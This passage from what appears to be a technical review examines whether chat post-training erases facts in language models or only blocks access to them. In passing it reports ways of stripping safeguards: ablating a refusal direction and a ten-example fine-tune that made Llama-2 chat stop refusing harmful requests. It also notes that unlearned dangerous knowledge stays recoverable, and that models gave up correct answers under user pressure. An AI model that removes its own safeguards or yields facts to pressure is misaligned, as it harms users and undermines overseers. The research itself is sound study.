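The right answer could disappear from the samples if a rival overtook it and the distribution also narrowed. Suppose the base model gives the right area a probability of 45% and its nearest rival 40%, and the chat model gives them 3% and 90%. Ten samples from the base model would almost certainly include the right area, but ten from the chat model would include it only 26% of the time. Either partial damage to the stored fact or a new preference for round numbers could have let the rival overtake the right area. The size of the base model's majorities would help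 to show how much had to change. If the right area usually won by one vote, a small shift could have reversed the result, but if it usually won nine votes out of ten, post-training must have made a much larger change.

The chat version of Gemma-3-27B hadn't narrowed completely either. For about 11 places, its samples included the right area, but not as the most common answer, compared with 7 for the base model. If narrowing hid the other answers, it must have affected some questions much more than others.

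### When the documents contain the answer

Chat models can also do worse than base models when they don't need to remember the answer. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested four pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, providing up to ten documents from a Wikipedia search with each question. They instructed the models to extract the answer from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if it wasn't there. On average, the base models did 20% better.

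One question was who played the Penguin in the television series *Batman*. The first document in the prompt named Burgess Meredith as the actor in the 1960s series, and also mentioned Danny DeVito, whom the film-makers had in mind for *Batman Returns*. Llama-2 7B base answered Meredith, but the chat version, using its template, answered DeVito. Like the Caulfield error, this answer names the wrong entity, and erasure can't explain it because the right name was in the prompt.

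The chat template lowered Llama-2 chat's scores. With one document per TriviaQA question, the base model scored 55.9%, while the chat model scored 32.6% without its template and 23.4% with it. Cuconasu and colleagues found that chat models with templates did not follow the request for a short answer. They limited responses to 50 tokens on TriviaQA and 15 on Natural Questions, so a long response could be cut off before it reached the answer. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 chat with its template never scored above 3.4% under this prompt.

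The base models also scored points by ignoring the instruction to reply "NO-RES" when the documents didn't contain the answer. They often gave the correct answer from memory, while the chat models more often replied "NO-RES". When Cuconasu and colleagues removed that instruction, the chat models recalled more answers from memory, but the base models remained ahead.

Following instructions in this way can hide most of what a model knows. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) gave six models questions with a note that no facts were available. The models scored 0.035 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, when the prompt told them to use only the supplied facts, and 0.299 on the same questions when the prompt was more permissive. The stricter instruction lowered the score by 88% without any change to the models' weights. Khalil and Mourad's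 completion prompts contain no such instruction, so instruction-following can't explain the areas that Gemma 3 lost when it was only given a sentence to finish.

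## Attempts to recover the missing answers

A single prompt, or even ten samples, can miss a fact that is still in the model. A more direct test is to take the questions a model has stopped answering and try to recover the answers in other ways, such as adding context, letting it reason first, changing the conversation or training it a little more.

Recovering a missing answer rules out erasure only if the right answer didn't come from luck, the prompt or new training, and a failed attempt to recover it proves little.

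### Three ways to fake a recovery

An exact definition of erasure comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They study the deliberate removal of dangerous knowledge, but the definition fits accidental loss too. Let θ be the parameters of a model that has learned Y, the answer to a question that nobody could guess, and let U be whatever later training does to those parameters. The information is gone if

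I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the answer had been different, the final parameters would have been the same apart from random variation. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so a recovery test looks for signs that the model's output still depends on the fact it once learned.

Lucky guesses can look like such signs. Suppose that a share s of the lost facts survives, that the new prompt recovers all of these, and that the model guesses a share g of the others. The recovery rate R is then s + (1 − s)g, which gives

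s = (R − g) / (1 − g)

On a four-option test, g is 0.25 under blind guessing, so a recovery rate of 60% means that only about 47% of the facts survived. On open questions, g is smaller but harder to measure. One estimate is a new prompt's success rate on questions that both versions of a model originally missed. For Llama-2 70B, the base version alone got 56 questions right, and both versions missed another 55. If a new prompt led the chat model to answer 28 of the 56 and 5 of the 55 correctly, the formula would give a surviving share of 45%. If it answered 25 of the 55 correctly instead, the share would be 8%. The estimate is rough because the 55 are probably harder to guess, and because both models may have stored some of those answers without producing them.

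A second problem is that the prompt can hint at the answer. A list of options contains it, and a paragraph about pop art in 1960s London narrows the possible answers to a few painters. The best control is to give the same hint to a model that never learned the fact. If that model also answers "Peter Blake", the hint was enough to produce the answer without knowledge of the fact.

The third problem is that retraining may teach the model the lost facts again. To prevent this, Deeb and Roger divide the facts into two groups, retrain on one and test on the other. This works only if knowing the facts in one group doesn't help a model guess those in the other, so they checked with randomly generated birthdays that a model had never seen. After they retrained it on some of the birthdays, the model scored at most 31.2% on the rest, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They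 also divide the damaged model's score by the score of the original model after the same retraining, so that practice at the test format doesn't count as recovery. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a similar control, a model trained from the start without the target facts.

Even a well-designed test can miss facts that a model still has. Deeb and Roger taught a model some birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays, which lowered the score on these to 35%. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its score on the others to 83%. The layers that had learned the birthdays hadn't changed, so it would be a mistake to count the remaining 15 points as forgetting.

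### Facts that models store but don't reliably recall

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark for separating what a model has stored from what it can recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models made by Google and OpenAI. One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. These are the six questions that determine how a fact is classified:

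| Question | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct, in two wordings | Only a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the other three | Love and Money |

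The other four questions are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse ones.

Each model answered every question eight times. The grade g(q) is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out answers that were too vague to judge. A fact f counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage (the set E_f), and as known if it passes all four of the questions without it (Q_f):

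encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for some q in E_f

known: g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f

The models answered the questions in Q_f both with and without "thinking", which is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Encoding was always measured without it, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored. Together the tests sort facts into five profiles, shown here as percentages of all facts:

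| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma-3-27B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

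The strongest models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro fails to recall 25.8% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 fails to recall 33.7%. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish these failures from missing knowledge.

The definitions make the gap look larger than it would on a trivia test, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes four out of four. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each question, it would "encode" 96% of the facts and "know" 41%, even with no difference between storage and recall. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect must be smaller. Luck alone doesn't explain the high encoding rate, because the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark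 from 50% to 99%.

GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, passing both reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded and both direct questions for 82.9%. It therefore failed about 17% of encoded facts when asked in the direction of the original text, and about 35% when it had to pass in both directions. TriviaQA asks each question in only one direction, so the 17% figure is the fairer comparison, though it is still a large share of stored facts to miss.

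The Wikipedia passage could also hint at the answer. It averages 116 words, and in the example it names the band's other three members. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that the passage made easy to guess, and Gemma-3-1B passed for only 14.3% of the facts with the same passages, so the passages don't simply reveal the answers. However, this control can't rule out that a larger model guesses better from the same clues.

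Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Low accuracy on obscure subjects, which Mallen and colleagues found in GPT-3, is therefore weak evidence that a modern model never stored the facts.

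Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. In Gemma 3, however, the share of encoded facts that the model directly recalled rose from about 6% at 1 billion parameters to about 47% at 27 billion. Recall failures also rose, from 13.0% of all facts to 31.6%, but mainly because the larger model had encoded more facts.

The study doesn't compare any model with its own base version, so these results don't show that chat training causes access failures. Base models may have as much trouble with a bare question, or more. Running the same test on the base and chat versions of Gemma-3-27B, which lost many areas in Khalil and Mourad's experiment, would help distinguish erased facts from facts that are harder to reach. If chat training erases facts, the encoded share should be lower in the chat version. If it makes them harder to reach, the encoded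 share should be about the same in both versions, while the known share should be lower in the chat version.

### What thinking brings back

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It also increased the number of questions that these models answered correctly almost every time. This second result is evidence against luck, which Calderon and colleagues considered as an explanation for the recovered facts. Thinking might make a model's answers varied enough that one in eight happens to be right, but more variety wouldn't make nearly all eight right.

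The paper also considers whether the models were deducing the answers from other facts. Deduction should work whether or not a model has stored the fact, yet thinking recovered the answer for at most 20% of the facts the models hadn't stored. This is weaker evidence, because a model that hasn't stored a fact probably knows less about the whole subject and so has less to reason from. But most of these questions need no deduction, and retrieving a stored answer is the simpler explanation.

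Prompting an ordinary chat model to reason may not work as well. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models gave at least one right answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer, which looks more like lucky guessing than recall.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so relearning can't explain any difference. They asked 2,000 short factual questions, half from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates, and half from the harder SimpleQA-Verified, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Thinking increased the share of questions with at least one right answer in every model tested. For Qwen3-32B on the harder set, the share nearly doubled in some comparisons. Questions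 labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, which again suggests that thinking improves recall rather than deduction.

Their cleverest experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the text was as long as the original. This filler contains no facts and so can't be a hint. The percentage of single answers that were correct still rose:

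| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

To test whether switching thinking on was enough to explain the improvement, Gekhman and colleagues used the filler sentence once instead of repeating it. This helped less, so the length of the filler also matters, presumably because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. On the harder questions, though, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens made the results worse.

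Some correct answers are thus missing only because the model had to answer immediately. Both Llama-2 versions in Thakur and colleagues' exam also had to do so, since the prompts led straight to a short answer. The lack of time to reason therefore can't by itself explain why only the chat model missed "Peter Blake", unless chat training made the fact slower to retrieve.

Filler text never helped as much as real thinking when the model had many attempts, so the content of the thinking also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash had recalled while thinking, removed any statement that connected the question to its answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. Given meaningless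 text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped by ruling out nine wrong names, much as answer options do, but it didn't give Birendra as the answer, so the model had to supply his name itself.

Thinking can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the harder questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the simpler questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. A recovery test that uses thinking should therefore count the right answers that thinking makes wrong as well as the wrong answers it corrects.

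Some evidence suggests that post-training aimed mostly at maths and code can leave a model using less of its factual knowledge than it could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an explicit request to think step by step. The models reasoned less well on these factual questions without the request, though they don't need it for maths or code. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers then improved their recall. The effect of the request is clearer evidence than this improvement, because training on trivia can also teach a model new facts.

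### Changing the prompt and the conversation

A language model usually has to infer what kind of text a prompt comes from. A question about a British artist might come from a quiz website, an exam or a conversation, and the model's next words depend on which of these the prompt most resembles. Fine-tuning could change this implicit inference without changing the facts the model has learned. According to Harmon and colleagues' review of earlier work, a 2024 paper by Kotha and others concluded that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces instead of erasing its abilities.

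If so, a prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring the lost answers back. Four solved trivia questions did restore 90% of the medical model's lost answers. But Khalil and Mourad's unfinished sentences didn't bring back Gemma 3's missing areas, even though they look very unlike a conversation. Either chat training damaged more than Gemma 3's choice of task, or an unfinished sentence about a lake isn't different enough from the chat data.

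Small changes of wording seem to have little effect on overall success rates. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that copied Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions of the same questions. Across all their models, none of the 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference in overall success rate after correction for the number of tests. But rewording could still recover particular answers, since the rates would be equal if it fixed 50 answers and spoiled 50 others.

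Earlier turns in a conversation can strongly affect whether a model answers correctly, as Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) showed with instruct models in *Knowledge After Collapse*. They started with facts that a model had given correctly when asked in two different wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer of the same type for up to four turns, stopping if the model accepted it. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct accepted the wrong answer for 300 of 313 facts. When asked about those 300 facts again, it answered 24 correctly in the same conversation and 267 in a new one.

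Those two tests ended with differently worded questions, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter version on 46 cases, with the same final question each time. The model gave 16 right answers after the full conversation and 42 when the earlier conversation contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. Its parameters had not changed, so all the wrong answers that disappeared were access failures or changes of policy. Some models recovered much better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, for example, gave in almost as often but then gave the correct answer for all 62 of those facts within the same conversation.

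Instructions can interfere with recall. When Dutta and colleagues removed the user's pressure but kept the model's own correct answer in the conversation, Llama got only 23 of the 46 right. The final question included an instruction to disregard any prior claims, which may have led Llama to disregard its own correct answer.

These experiments are useful here mainly for showing how often a recovery attempt fails when the model almost certainly knows the fact, since they included no base models and did not try to get the answer "Caulfield" from Llama-2. Llama 3.2 3B had answered each of the 300 questions correctly in two wordings, but starting a fresh conversation still failed to recover 33 of the answers, or 11%. Across the eight models the researchers ran on their own computers, this failure rate ranged from 2.5% to 21.5%. Four examples failed to restore 10% of the medical model's answers,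 which is well within that range, so those facts were not necessarily erased.

### Reversing the loss with more training

Retraining can recover facts that no prompt brings back, but with real trivia it is hard to know what the model had learned before. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing all the facts. They generated people with random names and six attributes: birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about 50,000 of them, which it did almost perfectly.

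Next they trained it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To see whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions, going through them once, and tested it on the other half. Retraining after 150 steps restored accuracy to nearly 100%. Retraining after all 62,500 steps on new people still restored it to 96%.

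About 96% of the old facts had survived, although the model could answer only 10% to 20% of the questions about them before the retraining, so most of the lost answers were failures of access rather than erasure. A model without the facts would almost never have guessed correctly, because there are 67,200 possible birthdays, 300 universities and 200 birth cities. Nor could it have relearned them from the retraining, because the attributes are independent, except that a person's employer determines where they work. The drop was measured on the first token of the answer and the recovery on exact match of the whole answer. Exact match is the harder test, so this difference makes the recovery look smaller, if anything.

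Although the retraining was only a single pass through half the old questions, it still covered about 150,000 questions. That is roughly 3,000 steps at the batch size used for the other fine-tuning, or about twenty times as many steps as it took to cause the drop. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a handful of examples would be enough.

By the end, the model answered questions about the new people with 99.9% accuracy. Those questions had exactly the same form as the ones about the old people, so the model clearly hadn't forgotten how to answer such questions. Most of its errors about the old people were therefore presumably well-formed wrong answers, such as the wrong university or city. In this controlled case, further training produced large numbers of what look like "Caulfield" errors while leaving nearly all the facts in place.

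Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. They write that performance is the sum of task alignment and knowledge, but a product would be more accurate, since a model that lacks either one can't answer. A loss of task alignment could also be either an access failure or a format failure. The question format didn't change in this experiment, which suggests an access failure, but that may not be the case in other experiments.

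Similar reversals have occurred in real chat models, though not with trivia. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on eight tasks in a row, its score on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again while it learned a later one. Llama-2 7B chat stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples that gave it a new identity, and training on ten examples of refusals restored 99% of its safety score. The Llama-2 result concerns the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

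*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines why training on some facts can bring back others, using networks simple enough to inspect. After a procedure meant to erase one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring it back. Measurements showed that this extra training mostly moved the parameters back along the path the erasure had taken, rather than changing them at random until the clause reappeared. The clauses shared some features, so repairing these for one clause repaired them for others.

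The invented biographies are an easier case than trivia. Each person had five biographies, and the model probably read each one dozens of times. A real model may have seen Blake's "The First Real Target" in only a few documents, and a weakly learned fact could be easier to destroy. Training on 20,000 new people is also much narrower than chat training, which may change many parts of a model.

The same method would still work on Llama-2 70B chat. A researcher could fine-tune it briefly on trivia questions that it still answers correctly, then ask it the 56 questions it lost and the 55 that neither version answered. If it now answered far more of the 56 than of the 55, chat training had probably disrupted something that many facts share, as in the biographies. If it didn't, erasure would be only one possible explanation. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on some facts may not recover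 others if each is hidden in a separate part of the network. Chat training might likewise have separately weakened the link to Blake, which practice on other painters wouldn't repair.

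## Evidence from inside the models

Prompting and retraining can show that a fact survived only if they get the model to produce the answer. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also examine the computation that leads to the answer. Their results suggest that post-training mostly leaves a model's facts in place and changes how the model uses them. However, nobody appears to have made these measurements on questions that a model answered correctly before chat training but not after, and some of the methods would give the same result whether or not a particular fact had been erased.

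A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. The list at a given layer is the token's hidden state. The layers also pass information between tokens, so the last token's hidden state comes to reflect the whole prompt. The model uses that hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token.

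### Finding where a fact affects the answer

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to compare Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B with their post-trained versions. They wrote pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Four solved examples in the prompt taught the model to respond with TRUE or FALSE. The procedure has three steps:

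1. Run the model on the true statement and save every hidden state.
2. Run it on the false statement.
3. Run it on the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the saved one from the same layer and position.

If the replacement moves the answer towards TRUE, that hidden state carries information the model uses to judge the statement. The size of the effect is

M = log [ P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) ]

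Repeating the third step for every layer and position and averaging over many pairs gives a map of where facts influence the answer. The influential positions were the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher in both model families.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues rescaled each one to its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero, so two maps agree automatically wherever neither shows a strong effect. The rescaling also hides the overall strength of the effects, so a map would look the same if post-training had halved every effect. Even after rescaling, some individual positions differed by up to half the scale. Each map is also an average over pairs, 238 of them for Llama and the cities,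 so it couldn't reveal the loss of one fact.

Du and colleagues also patched hidden states from one model into the other. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's way of representing facts and also develops new ways.

This is good evidence that the post-trained model can still use what the base model computes, at least for these statements. It doesn't show that the post-trained model can still do the computation itself. Suppose chat training had erased the link between "The First Real Target" and Peter Blake, and a researcher patched in the base model's hidden state for that question. The post-trained model might well answer "Blake", but only because the name came from the base model.

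### Reading truth from a hidden state

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means "true" and a low one "false". Du and colleagues calculated the weights by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones:

t = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

The result, t, is called a truth direction. The researchers calculated it from five kinds of statement and tested it on a sixth, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning one topic. The table gives the probe's accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B.

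| Statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Where inventors lived | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

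The base model's probe worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own probe. Du and colleagues also used the base model's truth direction to shift the instruct model's hidden states, which made it label "The city of Paris is in France" as false with almost complete certainty.

Post-training changed the direction for refusing harmful requests much more than the direction for judging truth. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. This fits the idea that post-training changes how a model answers. But refusing to explain how to make explosives may have little in common with declining to answer a trivia question.

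The study's main limit is that the model only has to judge easy statements. The disputed losses involve harder facts, and the model has to produce the name itself. The model tuned on medical questions could still recognize answers it had stopped producing, so we should expect a model to keep judging easy statements well even if its recall has worsened. Du and colleagues did check that their findings held for facts taken from the fine-tuning data, but post-training would tend to reinforce those facts.

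Patching also works poorly where a model performs badly. One pair of maps, from a fine-tuned version of Mistral, had a correlation of −0.08. That model gave TRUE an average probability of 78% on false statements about Spanish words. With a model like that, almost any patch seems to produce the answer TRUE, so the map doesn't show where the facts are. This is a serious problem for studying the questions a model gets wrong.

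### Right answers that models don't give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues studied answers that a model has to produce itself. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and count the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

K = (pairs with the right answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

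The question about the maker of the Volvo B58 had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was correct ranked five pairs correctly, and a probe of its hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

The comparison used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama-3 8B, mainly because Llama was fairly good at judging a proposed answer when asked directly.

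The probe preferred an answer missing from all 1,000 samples on 9% of questions, or 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording. It can't have succeeded here by favouring likely answers, because the model gave these answers very low probabilities. Their wording may have helped somewhat, because the correct answers in the probe's training data all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, as did the reference answers that Gekhman and colleagues added to the candidates.

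Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the reference answer was always among the candidates, accuracy was 32.0%. The models could often identify an answer that they would almost never have produced.

All three models were instruct models, but Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, did test base models on TriviaQA and other tasks. They trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, then used the probes to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question.

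The first two columns of results below show how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give accuracy, first for the model's ordinary answer and then for the answer the probe chose.

| Model | Best score from output | Probe | Ordinary answer | Probe's choice |
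|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base | 0.85 | 0.84 | 63% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 0.75 | 0.85 | 63% | 71% |
| Llama-3 8B base | 0.82 | 0.82 | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-3 8B instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 69% | 73% |

In the base models, the output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the probe did. In the instruct models, the probe worked as well as before, but the output probabilities were less reliable, especially in Mistral. Using the probe to choose answers also improved accuracy more in the instruct models. This is roughly what we'd expect if post-training left the internal information in place but weakened its connection to the answer.

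This comparison is the internal evidence closest to the original dispute, because the models had to answer trivia questions in their own words. But the instruct models' ordinary answers were at least as accurate as the base models', so there was no overall loss to explain. Orgad and colleagues also don't report which questions flipped. And the output probabilities may have become less informative simply because post-training made the models more confident in everything.

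The probe helped most when a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral's instruct model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer. On many questions, one wrong answer made up at least half of the samples and the right answer appeared at least once. On these, the probe chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 11% for the model's ordinary answer.

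"Caerleon" is the same kind of error as "Caulfield", a plausible name of the right type. For this question at least, the model had failed to access the correct name rather than lost it, unless its single correct answer was a lucky guess that the probe happened to score highly. Chat training alone doesn't explain such errors, because base models make them too. On similar questions, selecting answers with the probe gave the correct one 35% of the time for Llama-3 8B base, against 6% for the model's ordinary answer.

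Probes also have limits. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one kind of task usually didn't transfer well to tasks that need different skills. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly reveal whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is correct. Models produced wrong answers based on strong associations through nearly the same internal steps as correct ones. "Caulfield" could be an error of this kind, since he and Blake were both British painters of the same period. A probe that looked only at "Caulfield" might miss the error. Comparing "Blake" and "Caulfield" as answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do with their candidate answers, is a better test.

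### Putting the old parameters back

Another approach is to undo some of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this on models they had fine-tuned themselves. They first measured how reliably each base model completed thousands of facts about places, using 21 templates per topic and ten samples per prompt. They then fine-tuned the models on facts at one level of familiarity at a time and tested them on facts at every level.

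Llama-3-8B answered 55.3% of the test questions correctly after training on 240 facts that it hadn't been able to complete, but only 45.0% after training on 1,920 such facts. Some of this drop was on facts that the base model had known well. On those, the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts scored 83.5%, while one trained on the same number of well-known facts scored 93.2%.

Ye and colleagues then restored the original values of the parameters that had changed most. The table shows the effect on the two models trained on 1,920 facts.

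| Parameters restored | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on well-known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 55.2% |
| 1% | 46.7% | 55.9% |
| 5% | 49.9% | 57.3% |
| 20% | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| 40% | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Restoring a fifth of the parameters undid over 90% of the total change and recovered almost ten points of accuracy in the model trained on unknown facts. Accuracy also rose by about five points on topics that weren't in the training data. Most of the changes were therefore unnecessary for answering questions, and some were harmful. The most changed 1% of parameters accounted for about 70% of the total change, but restoring them recovered less than two points, so the largest changes weren't the main problem.

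This recovery is equally consistent with fine-tuning having erased the facts and with it having left them intact. The restored parameter values come from the base model, so they could bring back a fact even if fine-tuning had overwritten it. The experiment shows only that someone who has kept a copy of the base model can reverse the damage.

The near-zero score at 60% doesn't mean that the model had lost nearly all the facts. By then, Ye and colleagues had undone almost 99% of the total change, so the model was very close to the base model, which could complete many of these facts. The partly restored model may have gone back to continuing text instead of answering within the 16 tokens allowed, or its old and new parameters may not have worked together.

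The experiment covers only supervised fine-tuning on short factual questions, and the harmful changes from chat training may not be so easy to separate from the useful ones.

### Stored facts against a false prompt

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) found that small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models repeated false claims from a prompt less often after post-training. Each model received a false sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then the beginning of the same sentence to complete. The base models repeated the false claim 65% to 87% of the time. The instruct models, given identical prompts with no chat template, did so 22% to 37% of the time and mostly gave the stored fact instead. If post-training generally weakened stored facts, we might expect the instruct models to repeat the false claim more often than the base models.

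The difference almost disappeared when the false claim came in a longer, more convincing passage. Both versions then followed the claim at least 88% of the time. The results from the short prompts show that stored facts can have more influence on the answer after post-training. But most of the questions were about athletes, and facts like Messi's sport are far better known than Blake's painting. A model could retain these facts while losing facts it had learned less well.

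### What erasure would look like

A measurement of a model's internals would be evidence of erasure only if it detected the fact in the base model and detected no more of it in the chat model than in a model that had never learned it. A measurement that failed to detect the fact in the base model might just be too weak. If it detected more of the fact in the chat model than in the model that had never learned it, chat training might only have weakened the fact's representation.

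For Llama-2 70B, a researcher could train one probe on the base model and another on the chat model, using questions that both models still answer correctly. Each probe would rank possible answers to the 56 questions that the chat model lost. If the base model's probe usually put the right answer first and the chat model's probe did no better than guessing, erasure would be a much more likely explanation. If both probes put "Blake" first, the chat model must still have some information linking the painting to him.

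Patching could test access more directly if both hidden states came from the chat model. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) uses such a design on models that had learned facts only as plain statements. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, a list-style prompt retrieved only 4% of the facts that a plain statement could retrieve, but rewriting the prompt raised this to 99.5%. The researchers patched hidden states from the prompt that worked into the one that failed. As controls, they used a random state and a state from a different fact.

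A hidden state from a question about a different fact is particularly useful here because it can't supply the missing answer. Suppose a researcher took one from a painter question that the chat model still answers and patched it into the question about "The First Real Target". If the model then produced "Blake", the patch would have restored access to a fact the model had kept.

Nobody appears to have published a test of hidden states on the questions that a model answered correctly before chat training but not after. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a study of medical fine-tuning, comes closest, but it tested recognition only from the model's output, and the model wasn't a chat model.

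Two studies of other kinds of forgetting suggest what such a test might find. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined models after training meant to remove certain knowledge. It trained a small decoder at each layer to turn hidden states back into text, then tested the decoders on material held out from their training. They could still recover much of the targeted knowledge, so the models' training had mostly suppressed it rather than erased it. If methods designed to erase knowledge often fail, chat training seems unlikely to erase much by accident, although it is usually longer and changes the model more broadly.

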